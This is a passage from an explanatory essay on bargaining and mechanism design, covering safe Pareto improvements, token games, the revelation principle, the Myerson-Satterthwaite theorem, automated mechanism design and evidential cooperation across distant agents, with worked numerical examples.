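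*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a third party who decides which game Alice and Bob will play. If every outcome of one game corresponds to a better outcome of the other, the third party can choose the better game without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. Predicting equilibria is the usual way to compare games, but it is hard when a game has several.

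### What if safety makes agents bolder?

The guarantee applies only to representatives whose dispositions stay fixed. Once both principals have adopted the new instructions, each gets 1 instead of −5 if both representatives demand. A principal who could still replace its representative would then want one that always demands, because demanding yields 1 instead of 0 against a demand, and 2 instead of 1 against a representative that refrains. Suppose agent 1 would have won the territory and received 2. If agent 2 responds to the new instructions by sending a representative that demands, agent 1 gets only 1. The improvement is then no longer safe for agent 1, so the principals must fix their representatives' dispositions before the change, or at least without regard to it.

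*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this problem for agents that submit programs that can read one another. The agents have probabilistic beliefs about what the others will submit, and these beliefs may conflict. Here, a safe Pareto improvement is a transformation of the programs that leaves every agent at least as well off, whichever programs they started with.

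Such transformations can be built through "renegotiation". Each program has a default way of playing and a rule for replacing inefficient outcomes with better ones. The programs first compute the outcome of their defaults. If it is inefficient and their rules select the same replacement, one that is better for both, they play that instead. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers can each dare or swerve.

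| | Agent 2 dares | Agent 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Agent 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Two programs that dare by default would crash when they meet. Renegotiation lets them avoid the crash while keeping their aggressive defaults, which may still win against a partner that swerves.

The programs still have to agree on which outcome should replace the crash. If agent 1's program accepts only (5, 1) and agent 2's accepts only (1, 5), they will still crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each agent should always be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. The agent loses nothing by this, because every efficient agreement would give it at least that much. In Chicken this floor is 1 for each agent, so well-chosen programs never leave either driver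 with −9. In the asymmetric concert game, the floor is 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, which matches the limits Stastny and colleagues derived.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that agents cannot, in general, count on more than this floor. Sometimes the floor is no better than conflict. If two agents are dividing 10 and both get 0 when they fail to agree, each agent's worst efficient outcome gives everything to the other, so the floor is also 0. The floor protects agents only when conflict is worse than conceding completely, as it is in Chicken.

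The main assumption about beliefs rules out the bolder partner described above, because it requires an agent to expect that its willingness to renegotiate won't lead the others to submit more aggressive programs or treat it more harshly. A program that could detect this willingness might well dare against partners that will renegotiate and swerve against those that won't. An agent that expects to meet many such programs has a reason not to renegotiate.

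### Keeping the stakes real

Another approach is to keep conflict bad for the principals themselves. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use "token games". Agents first commit to act in the real game according to their moves in a token game, then make those moves, which are otherwise meaningless, such as writing a word on a piece of paper. In terms of the agents' actual payoffs, the token game must be isomorphic to the original game and better for them in each corresponding outcome.

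Suppose agent 2 in the game of Chicken has a third option, to concede. Conceding gives agent 1 a payoff of 8 and agent 2 a payoff of 0, whatever agent 1 does. Swerving is always better for agent 2, so it would never concede. But the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, and the agents can share it through payments.

If agent 1's token is "dare" and agent 2's is "swerve", agent 2 concedes and agent 1 pays it 3, so the result is (5, 3) instead of (5, 1). If the tokens are reversed, agent 2 still concedes but receives 5, and the result is (3, 5). If both write "swerve", the payment is 4 and each gets 4. If both write "dare", the agents use a lottery that makes them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each averages −2 instead of −9. In every case, an agent that would have got v now gets 0.5v + 2.5. This rescaling leaves the strategic problem the same, and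 an agent whose partner dares still does better to swerve, which gives it 3, than to dare, which gives it −2.

A direct agreement might be impossible here. If each agent expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 from playing Chicken and would reject any fixed agreement that gives it less. No agreement can satisfy both, because that would take a total of 10 and only 8 is available. The agents also have an incentive to exaggerate their confidence. Under the token game, neither agent needs to abandon its expectation or even reveal it, because an agent still gets 5 if its expectation turns out to be right.

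Outcomes that are already as good as possible limit what token games can change. In the demand game, the payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 all occur in outcomes with the highest total, so a token game with payments must leave them unchanged. Any change of scale that keeps two or more payoffs the same keeps them all the same, so the −5 would also have to stay. Oesterheld and Conitzer's method avoids this restriction by giving the representatives payoffs that differ from the principals'. Agents must therefore choose between a method that requires representatives to act on fictitious payoffs and one that cannot help in some games.

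Preserving the game's structure can also require an agent to destroy its own gains. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, the agents replace an outcome worth (4, 0) with one worth (5, 5), but agent 2 then destroys its own 5, leaving (5, 0). If agent 2 kept the 5, the token game would no longer match the original, and agent 1 couldn't rely on agent 2 to play it in the same way. In two-agent games where token games don't work without destroying utility, giving agents the ability to destroy it can help at most one of them.

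Agents can replace some of this waste with payments to an outsider. In Chicken without the option to concede, every outcome has a total of 6 except the crash, which has −18. The agents can sell a security that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they play an outcome with a total of 6 instead of crashing, pay out the 24, and end up with −9 each, the same as if they had crashed. If both play the mixed equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6, so the security pays out with probability 1/36 and is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The agents split this price, which leaves each better off by about 0.33 whatever happens.

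The buyer is making an ordinary bet and could lose money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also have to assume that the buyer can't influence how the agents play, since the buyer would gain 24 from provoking them. The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a crash more likely. They also must not learn the price until they have played, in case it changes what they expect of each other.

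To see how often these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-agent games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Token games with payments produced larger safe Pareto improvements than earlier methods, and produced them much more often. Allowing agents to rule out actions that a mixture of other actions dominates increased how often improvements were found by 11% to 53%, depending on the method. The payoffs were independent of each other, unlike those in most real disputes, so these frequencies are better for comparing methods than for estimating how often people could use them.

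### Which safe improvement?

A game often has many safe Pareto improvements, and agents may disagree about which to adopt. In Chicken with the option to concede, agents who can make payments could use the token game described above, or they could raise either agent's payoff by 2 in every outcome and leave the other's unchanged. All three changes are safe Pareto improvements.

| Outcome of the original game | Original payoffs | Token game above | Agent 1 gets 2 more | Agent 2 gets 2 more |
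|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −7, −9 | −9, −7 |
| Agent 1 dares, agent 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Agent 1 swerves, agent 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |

Agent 1 prefers the third column of payoffs to the second if it expects to win, because it would get 7 instead of 5. If it thinks a crash is likely, it prefers the second, because it would get −2 instead of −7. Every agent can accept each of these improvements without predicting how the game would go, but its choice between them depends on that prediction. An agent also still has an incentive to bluff about what it expects.

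Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat the choice as a bargaining problem in which the possible agreements are the safe improvements and the disagreement point is the original game. They found that payments tend to make this problem harder because they let agents shift gains between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's method found improvements less often and tended to leave agents with less to bargain over.

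The agents could apply the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to this new problem, but they might again favour different rules. They could also commit early to accepting only their favourite improvement, which would start another commitment race. If both did so in the example, they would be back in the original game of Chicken, with the same risk of a crash as without safe Pareto improvements.

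## What follows from searching every protocol when values are private?

Bluffing matters more when each agent knows only its own values. A seller can exaggerate what an item is worth to it, a buyer can play down its interest, and they may lose a trade that both wanted. One could try infinitely many protocols to prevent this, including sealed bids, rounds of offers and mediators with complicated rules, but economists have found a way to study them all at once.

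### The revelation principle

In one simple trading protocol, a seller and a buyer each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices, and otherwise the seller keeps the item. The item is worth c to the seller and v to the buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each agent knows only its own.

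Honesty isn't the best strategy in this game, because a seller that writes slightly more than c gets a higher price whenever the trade still goes through. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller writes (2/3)c + 1/4 and the buyer writes (2/3)v + 1/12. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.9, they write 0.45 and 0.68 and trade at about 0.57. If c is 0.5 and v is 0.7, they write 0.58 and 0.55, so they don't trade, although both could have gained from trading.

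Suppose a trusted broker offers to do the exaggerating for them. Each agent privately tells the broker its value. The broker works out what price each would have written in equilibrium and applies the original rules to those prices. If both agents are honest, they trade when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (c + v + 0.5)/3, as before. Neither has a reason to lie, because lying to the broker has the same effect as writing a different price in the original game, and in equilibrium no agent could gain by doing that.

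The same construction works for any protocol, however many rounds or messages it has. An equilibrium specifies what each agent would do for every value it might have. A broker can therefore ask the agents for their values, carry out their equilibrium strategies for those values and produce the same outcome. If an agent could gain by misreporting, it could also have gained in the original protocol by acting as if it had different values, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, call this well-known result the revelation principle.

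A protocol is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium. By the revelation principle, a modeller can find out what any protocol could achieve by searching only the incentive-compatible protocols that ask agents for their values directly. In a lecture published by the Nobel Prize (2018) organisation, Roger Myerson calls it remarkable that such a simple principle characterises all the equilibria of all possible games.

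The principle does not show which equilibrium agents will play. The price-writing game has many equilibria besides Chatterjee and Samuelson's, and *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) cites work showing that their expected gains range from zero up to the level of Chatterjee and Samuelson's. The broker's protocol may also have equilibria in which agents lie about their values. The construction also assumes that the broker sticks to its announced plan after learning everyone's values.

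### How much trade is possible?

A trade creates a gain of v − c, which the price divides between the two agents. With perfect trade, the agents would trade whenever v is greater than c. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 1/3 per trade, so the expected gain is 1/6. With a fixed price of 1/2, both agents accept only if v is at least 1/2 and c is at most 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. The average gain per trade is then 1/2, so the expected gain is only 1/8.

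No protocol can reach 1/6 without outside money, because agents need a reason to be honest. A buyer with a value of 0.6 can pretend that its value is 0.5. Under perfect trade, a buyer that reports 0.5 gets the item with probability 0.5. The item is worth 0.1 more to the pretender than to a buyer whose value really is 0.5, so the pretender would gain 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 more than that buyer. To keep the pretender honest, the protocol must let it gain at least that much more when it reports 0.6.

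Adding up these differences in ever smaller steps from 0 to v shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Keeping both sides honest under perfect trade therefore requires average gains of at least 1/3 in total, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to provide the rest.

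A protocol can reduce the gains it must leave to the agents by giving up some trades. In this example, allowing a seller with value c to trade with a buyer with value v creates a gain of v − c, but it also adds 1 − (v − c) to the gains the agents must receive to be honest. The total gains from trade must cover the total the agents must receive, so v − c must average at least 1/2 across the trades that take place.

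The best protocol therefore adds trades in order of difference, largest first, until their average difference falls to 1/2. If agents trade whenever the difference is at least t, the average difference is (1 + 2t)/3, which equals 1/2 when t is 1/4. They then trade 9/32 of the time, and the expected gain is 9/64. The price-writing game achieves this in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, so no protocol can improve on it.

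| Protocol | When agents trade | Chance of trade | Expected gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trade, with a subsidy | v > c | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best protocol without a subsidy | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | v ≥ c + 1/2 | 13% | 1/12 | 50% |

In the last row, the broker keeps half of the expected gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that such a broker can make money only by restricting trade.

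The best protocol, the price-writing game, requires each agent to know how likely the other's possible values are and to expect the other to play its part in the equilibrium. A fixed price requires neither, because an honest answer is best whatever the other agent does. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Hagerty and Rogerson that fixed prices, and lotteries over them, are the only protocols with this property that are voluntary and pass every payment directly from the buyer to the seller. A fixed price p yields p(1 − p)/2 in the example, so such protocols can achieve at most 1/8, which is 75% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 84% for the price-writing game.

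### The impossibility theorem and its conditions

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the problem is general. One seller owns a single indivisible item and one buyer may want it. Their values are independent, and each agent knows only its own. Each value has a continuous and positive probability density over some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so that it's uncertain whether the agents should trade. Both agents are risk neutral and care about money in the same way whether or not they have the item. Under these conditions, no protocol can have all of the following properties without an outside subsidy:

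- The agents act in equilibrium.
- Every agent, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by refusing to take part.
- The buyer gets the item exactly when it values it more than the seller does.

The theorem covers every protocol, so agents can't avoid losing some good trades by replacing haggling with a better procedure. A result about haggling alone would leave that possibility open. The theorem also counts against the view associated with Coase, described earlier, that people who can bargain freely will reach efficient results.

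Each condition matters. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. The agents should trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and that is the only case where both accept a fixed price of 2, so trade is perfect. But if every value in the overlapping intervals has positive density, however small, perfect trade is impossible again.

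When the agents' values are correlated, a protocol can also avoid the inefficiency by using each agent's report to check the other's. Shared ownership is another solution. Schottmüller cites a 1987 result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer that the inefficiency can disappear if both agents own a share of the item from the start. A co-owner who doesn't know whether it will buy or sell has less to gain from exaggerating.

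Agents can do better by knowing less about their own values. In Schottmüller's version of the uniform example, the buyer learns only whether its value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether its value is below 2/3. If both answers are yes, they trade at a price of 1/2. Both are willing because the item is then worth 2/3 to the buyer and 1/3 to the seller on average. They trade 4/9 of the time, and the expected gain is 4/27, or 88.9% of the maximum. Some of these trades lose value, as when the buyer's value is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.6. But agents who know less have less private information, so the protocol can leave them less in return for honesty. In a computer search that allowed each agent up to four signals, Schottmüller found a scheme that reaches 97.5% of the maximum.

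The theorem shows that some gains from trade must be lost, but not how much. For other distributions of values, the loss can be larger than the 16% in the uniform example. Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that the best protocol always achieves at least half of the gains from perfect trade, as long as the two values are independent. They also constructed distributions for which the best protocol's share comes arbitrarily close to half, so the bound can't be raised. Researchers had previously known only that the worst-case share lay between 31.7% and 73.6%.

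Further restrictions on values improve the guarantee. In *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) show that if each agent has only two possible values, the best protocol achieves at least 8/9 of the maximum. If the buyer has two possible values and the seller any finite number, it achieves at least 4/5. The same bounds hold in markets where many buyers and sellers compete for partners, provided each trades at most once.

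### Letting a computer search

Most decisions are more complicated than a sale, and few have a formula for the best protocol. In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer designs a protocol for each case. The chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* explains the method.

The designer lists the possible outcomes, each agent's possible values ("types"), how likely each type is, and what each outcome is worth to each type. The designer also chooses an objective, such as the agents' total utility. By the revelation principle, a protocol is then a table that gives any payments and the probability of each outcome for every combination of reported types.

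These probabilities and payments are the unknowns. For each agent i, each true type θ and each false type θ′, the table must satisfy

expected utility of i from reporting θ ≥ expected utility of i from reporting θ′,

where i's true type is θ in both cases and the others report honestly. Further inequalities can ensure that agents are willing to take part. Every expected utility is a sum of the unknowns multiplied by known numbers, and so is the objective. The search is therefore a linear program, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently. Its solution is the best of *all* protocols for the case at hand, including those that nobody has thought of.

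The chapter's smallest example is a divorcing couple who own a painting. Each spouse cares little about it with probability 0.8 and a lot with probability 0.2. Getting the painting is worth 2 to a spouse who cares little and 100 to one who cares a lot. Joint ownership is worth half as much, losing the painting to the other spouse is worth 0, and burning it is worth −10 to each. An arbitrator who knew how much each spouse cared could achieve an expected total utility of 37.3.

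| Protocols in the search | What the best one does | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| No lotteries or payments; honesty is best whatever the other reports | Always gives the painting to the same spouse | 21.6 |
| No lotteries or payments; honesty is best if the other is honest | Gives it to a spouse who alone claims to care a lot, and burns it if both do | 32.5 |
| The same, with lotteries | Burns it with probability 0.45 if both claim to care a lot | 35.1 |
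| Payments but no lotteries; honesty is best whatever the other reports | Charges the wife 2 if she claims to care a lot | 36.9 |

Burning the painting is the worst outcome for both spouses, but without that threat, each would claim to care a lot. The payment in the last row also discourages this, with a much smaller loss. The total includes the payment as a loss to the couple, as if the money went to someone else.

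Searches like this can improve on standard designs. In an auction of two items to two bidders, each with four equally likely types, the computer found rules with an expected revenue of 3.94 for the seller, compared with 2.69 for the standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction. The result applies only to the listed types and probabilities, so the computer has to solve a new problem if they change.

The table grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with ten types each and four possible outcomes require 400 probabilities, while ten such agents require 40 billion. For any fixed number of agents, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of types and outcomes. But if the designer forbids lotteries, the problem becomes NP-complete even when only one agent reports its type, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Allowing lotteries can also lead to a better protocol.

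### Searches that only sample

When the table is too large or values are hard to list, researchers can use a learning system to generate protocols and keep the best ones. *RegretNet*, for example, represents an auction as a neural network and trains it to raise revenue while keeping bidders' gains from lying small.

Language models can write protocols as programs that people can read. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) has a model write candidate protocols as code, then evolves them to raise their scores. If a candidate gives agents a reason to lie, a repair step changes it until it no longer does, which lowers its score somewhat.

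*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) applies a similar method to hospitals. Each candidate policy is a program that can use only a fixed set of administrative levers. The system scores candidates in repeated simulations where healthcare providers adapt to the policy for their own benefit, with constraints on safety and access to care. This tests policies against the responses the simulated providers find, but a real provider might find a better one.

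These searches can discover a good protocol, but they can't show that no better one exists. A linear program covers every protocol for the listed types, so if it finds none that reaches a target, none exists. Even a careful numerical search can miss the extreme case. Schottmüller searched a grid of trading problems with two types per agent for the one where the best protocol performs worst, and found a share of 0.892. The exact figure is 8/9, or about 0.889, and only Liu, Qin and Wang's later proof could show that the difference was this small.

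A third kind of study keeps the protocol fixed and trains the agents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) studies language models that bargain through alternating offers, and finds that even the strongest miss some gains from trade. They may still be bargaining well, because perfectly rational agents would also miss some beneficial trades where the conditions of the impossibility theorem hold. One should therefore compare their results with those of the best possible protocol, not with the full gains from trade.

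Both linear programs and learned designs also need a description of what agents want. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) objects that existing methods mostly assume explicit utilities, a finite list of actions and a fairly stable environment, while general-purpose AI agents in a network have open-ended tasks and look for loopholes in the rules. It proposes revising the text of a protocol in response to written feedback about attacks and losses. This allows the search to include more kinds of protocols, but no longer guarantees that it covers all of them.

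### When the agents choose the protocol themselves

An outside designer has chosen the protocol in every example so far. Agents who have to adopt one themselves may get different results depending on whether they already know their values.

If the buyer and seller in the uniform example sign a contract before either learns its value, they can use a protocol by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieves perfect trade without a subsidy. Keeping both agents honest requires total gains of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so the agents have to cover the difference, for instance by giving up 1/12 each. An agent that doesn't yet know its value expects to gain 1/6 − 1/12, or 1/12, and should sign. A buyer that already knows its value v expects v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41, so about 41% of buyers would refuse, as would the same share of sellers.

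*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies this interaction between private information and the timing of commitment. Agreeing early helps because the agents don't yet know who will lose by the agreement, but agents who meet only after learning what they want can't do this.

They face a further problem, because an agent's proposal can reveal its values. Suppose two agents must choose between plans A, B and C. Agent 1 is equally likely to be cautious or ambitious, and agent 2 is equally likely to be tolerant or vulnerable. Each knows only its own type.

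| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1, cautious** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1, ambitious** | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| **Agent 2, tolerant** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2, vulnerable** | 2 | 1 | −8 |

One rule selects B if agent 2 is vulnerable. If agent 2 is tolerant, the rule selects A when agent 1 is cautious and C when agent 1 is ambitious. Honesty is an equilibrium. For example, a tolerant agent 2 gets either 2 or 0 by being honest, an average of 1, and would also get 1 by pretending to be vulnerable. No other incentive-compatible rule makes some type better off without making another type worse off, so an outside designer could reasonably choose this one.

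But if agent 1 is cautious, it will suggest dropping the rule and choosing A. Agent 2 likes A best whatever its type, so it accepts, and both agents have rejected an efficient rule.

The rule works only while agent 2 is uncertain about agent 1's values, so it also fails when agent 1 is ambitious and makes no such suggestion. Agent 2 can infer from the silence that agent 1 is ambitious. If agent 2 is tolerant, it now expects the rule to select C, which is worth 0 to it, so it claims to be vulnerable and gets 1 from B. Agent 1 ends up with 4 instead of the 6.5 it could have expected on average under the rule.

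Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, call a rule durable if it can resist unanimous rejection of this kind. They prove that some efficient rules are durable, so agents who already know their values need not settle for an inefficient one. But a search on their behalf has to exclude rules that the agents would abandon after discussing them. This requirement resembles the test of whether a voting rule would select itself, except that the voters in that test knew each other's preferences.

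Honest reporting is also risky if whoever runs the protocol can change it later. A seller that has learned a buyer's true value could cancel the agreed price and demand nearly all of that value, so the buyer would not want to reveal it. The ordinary revelation principle fails in this case. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) develops a substitute in which a protocol specifies both the outcome and how much the designer learns. The search then includes protocols that limit what the designer learns.

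### When several parties offer protocols

The simple revelation principle also fails when several parties each design a protocol for the same agents. A single designer only needs to learn what the agents want. When designers compete, the agents also know what the other designers are offering, and a protocol can use that information.

Suppose two shops can supply an item at no cost, and three customers are each known to value it at 10. If the shops can ask customers only for their values, they learn nothing new, so each can only set a price. Each gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches zero. A shop could instead charge 10 and promise to match any lower price that most customers report seeing at the other shop. If the other shop cuts its price to 9, the customers report it, the first shop matches it, and the cut attracts nobody. So both shops can keep charging 10. No single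 customer can gain by inventing a lower price, because the other two would contradict it.

A search limited to protocols in which participants report their values would miss this equilibrium. Its results would suggest that competition protects the customers, even though protocols that respond to each other can support the monopoly price.

The obvious remedy is for agents to report the other designers' protocols along with their own values. But those protocols may themselves depend on reports about protocols, which depend on further reports, and so on. Epstein and Peters, in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, solved this in the 1990s by constructing a "universal" set of protocols into which one can translate any list a modeller might choose. They call an equilibrium robust if it remains an equilibrium when designers may offer anything in the universal set. In the example, the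 equilibrium price is zero if shops can only set prices, but testing whether that equilibrium is robust requires letting them offer price-matching and every other promise.

Searching every protocol is less informative here than in bilateral trade. Yamashita showed in 2010 that, with three or more agents, competing designers can support any non-random outcome that gives the agents no reason to lie and gives each designer more than a certain minimum. This is a folk theorem, much like the one for programs that read each other.

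Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that even the universal set is incomplete, because it assumes each designer announces its protocol publicly. A designer might instead tell different agents different things, as when an auctioneer discloses the minimum price to only some bidders. In one of the paper's examples, the agents can jointly hold a designer to its worst possible payoff. By privately telling one agent how its protocol will work, the designer gives that agent a reason to take its side, and can then guarantee itself a higher payoff.

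In another example, two designers want to coordinate their decisions with each other and with the agents' types. One designer gives each agent a private signal that means nothing by itself but reveals the designer's decision when combined with the other agents' signals. The agents pass these signals on to the second designer without knowing what they reveal. No protocol in Epstein and Peters's universal set can achieve this coordination.

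Attar and colleagues prove a new revelation principle that covers these possibilities. Each designer sends private signals to the agents, then asks each agent for its type and for the signals it received from the other designers. One round of signals and reports is enough to reproduce the outcome of any longer exchange. The result still assumes that designers don't communicate directly with each other and that agents communicate only with designers.

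## Can agents that never interact cooperate across differing values?

Programs, contracts and private signals all require some contact between the agents. Two civilisations so far apart that light can never travel between them can't exchange messages or inspect each other's code, and no court could enforce an agreement between them. Oesterheld argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that such agents may still be able to cooperate.

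The argument extends a point about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where an agent's choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Cosmologists have several reasons to think the universe is very large and perhaps infinite. If so, it probably contains many agents who reason much as people on Earth do, and some of them will have different values. If they also care about what happens outside their own region, each could benefit from the others' help. An agent that gives some weight to the others' values then has evidence that they give some weight to its own. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

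In the two-site example, each foundation gives away resources at its own site and benefits only from what the other does elsewhere, so the sites could be in different galaxies. At that distance, the foundations have no way to make one gift depend on the other. ECL relies instead on the evidence each choice provides about the other, so standard causal decision theorists have no reason to take part.

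ECL could change some ordinary priorities. Treutlein gives the example of moral advocacy. An altruist who campaigns for their own values gets evidence that altruists elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and these efforts may cancel out.

### Types, beliefs and gains from trade

Treutlein's model has n agents, each in its own region. An agent's type describes its values and circumstances. Each agent knows its own type but not the others'. An agent of type t assigns probability p(s | t) to another agent being of type s. These probabilities can also reflect uncertainty about how many agents reason in a way that makes ECL possible.

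The model assumes that utilities are additive, meaning that an agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to what happens in each region. This assumption fits someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness or someone who wants a particular symphony to exist somewhere, for whom one copy is enough.

Let u(s→t) be the utility that one agent of type s produces for type t. The expected utility of an agent of type t is then

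EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × the sum over all types s of p(s | t) u(s→t).

The first term is what the agent achieves in its own region. With a million agents it hardly matters, because nearly everything the agent cares about happens elsewhere. A compromise then benefits type t if

the sum over other types s of p(s | t) × (what t gains when one agent of type s compromises)

is at least

p(t | t) × (what t loses when one agent of type t compromises).

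When an agent compromises, other agents with the same values do too, and most of the loss to those values comes from what the other agents give up. An agent that is certain everyone shares its values has nobody to trade with. It also can't expect to gain from a type of agent that it is certain doesn't exist.

### How much can agents gain?

Suppose many agents have one unit of resources each, and there are two projects with the square-root returns of the two-site example. Each agent values one project and believes that any other agent values the other project with probability q. The agents who value each project can believe that those who value the other are rarer. This can happen when agents tend to share values but nobody knows in advance which values are common, because an agent's own values are then evidence of which ones are.

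If every agent keeps a share x for its own project, each expects a benefit per distant agent of

(1 − q)√x + q√(1 − x).

Keeping everything yields 1 − q. The best x makes √x and √(1 − x) proportional to 1 − q and q, which yields √((1 − q)² + q²). When q is 0.5, the best x yields 0.71, which is 41% more than the 0.5 from keeping everything.

Treutlein compares square-root returns with logarithmic ones, which diminish faster. Suppose, for example, that a project's benefit from a share r is the natural logarithm of 1 + 99r. The first 9% of a unit then produces half the benefit of the whole unit.

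| Probability q that another agent has the other values | Share given away, square root | Gain, square root | Share given away, logarithm | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% | 24% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% | 3.5% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls roughly with the square of q, an effect that Stuart Armstrong named the "double decrease". As agents with the other values become rarer, an agent has less to gain from each promise of help, and the gifts in the best compromise also become smaller. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly because a small gift still does a lot of good. The value of ECL therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish as well as on how many agents have other values.

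### Which compromises can agents expect?

Treutlein models this kind of reasoning with the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which every action an agent might take has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. A Nash equilibrium can't represent this reasoning because each agent takes the others' actions as given. With additive utilities, agents in a Nash equilibrium therefore optimise only for their own values.

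Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma both agents cooperate with probability 0.98, both defect with probability 0.0198, and each of the two outcomes where only one cooperates has probability 0.0001. An agent that learned it was going to cooperate would expect a payoff of almost 2. An agent that learned it was going to defect would expect only about 1.01, because the other agent would almost certainly be defecting too. Spohn's definition lets the probability of every outcome except mutual cooperation shrink towards zero while these comparisons still hold. In the limit both agents cooperate, and neither would expect a higher payoff if it learned it was going to defect.

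Spohn proved a folk theorem for dependency equilibria, and Treutlein generalises it to agents who are uncertain about each other's types and can choose from a continuous range of actions. Any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be in some Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. This holds if each agent believes that, were it to deviate from that outcome, the others would turn out to be playing their parts in the Nash equilibrium. The most it could then get by deviating is its Nash payoff, which is no more than it gets from the original outcome.

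In the two-site example, this allows the same outcomes as the folk theorem for programs, including the wasteful ones. But these agents can't respond to a deviation as the programs could, so only their beliefs can sustain those outcomes. The theorem describes beliefs that would support a compromise without showing that a reasonable agent would hold them.

It also leaves the agents with a bargaining problem they can't negotiate over. Treutlein suggests that the Nash rule could serve as a focal point, since distant agents might find its axioms plausible for the same reasons people on Earth do.

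### Influence on whom?

So far, the comparison has been between a universe where everyone compromises and one where nobody does. An individual agent must also ask how much it can infer about other agents from its own choice. Philosophers sometimes call this connection its acausal influence on them, although its choice does not affect them.

Suppose there are a million agents, and 10,000 of them share a particular agent's values. Each agent can either produce $1 for its own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among the values of all million agents. The agent's choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if the two agents share values and by 0.001 if they don't.

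If the agent keeps the money for its own values, it can expect about 20 others who share those values to do the same as a result, so its values get about $21, including its own dollar. If it shares, its values get three cents from each agent that shares as a result. That comes to 60 cents from the 20 agents with the same values, $29.70 from the 990 with different values, and three cents from the agent itself. The total is about $30, so sharing is better.

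Halving both influences would lower these totals to about $11 and $15 without changing the decision. Halving only the agent's influence on agents with different values would reduce the value of sharing to about $15.50, well below the $21 from keeping. In this example, sharing is better only if the agent's influence on those with different values is more than about a third of its influence on those with the same values. The absolute size of these influences hardly matters if there are enough agents.

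The same ratio, ρ, enters the calculation for the two projects. With q = 0.5, the best gift yields 41% more than keeping everything when ρ is 1, 12% more when it is 0.5, and 0.5% more when it is 0.1. These percentages refer to what the agent can expect to achieve through the agents its choice influences. With square-root returns, a small enough gift is always worthwhile, because giving away the first bit of resources sets the giver back so little. In the example with fixed dollar amounts, a low ratio rules out sharing.

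### Deals between unequal agents

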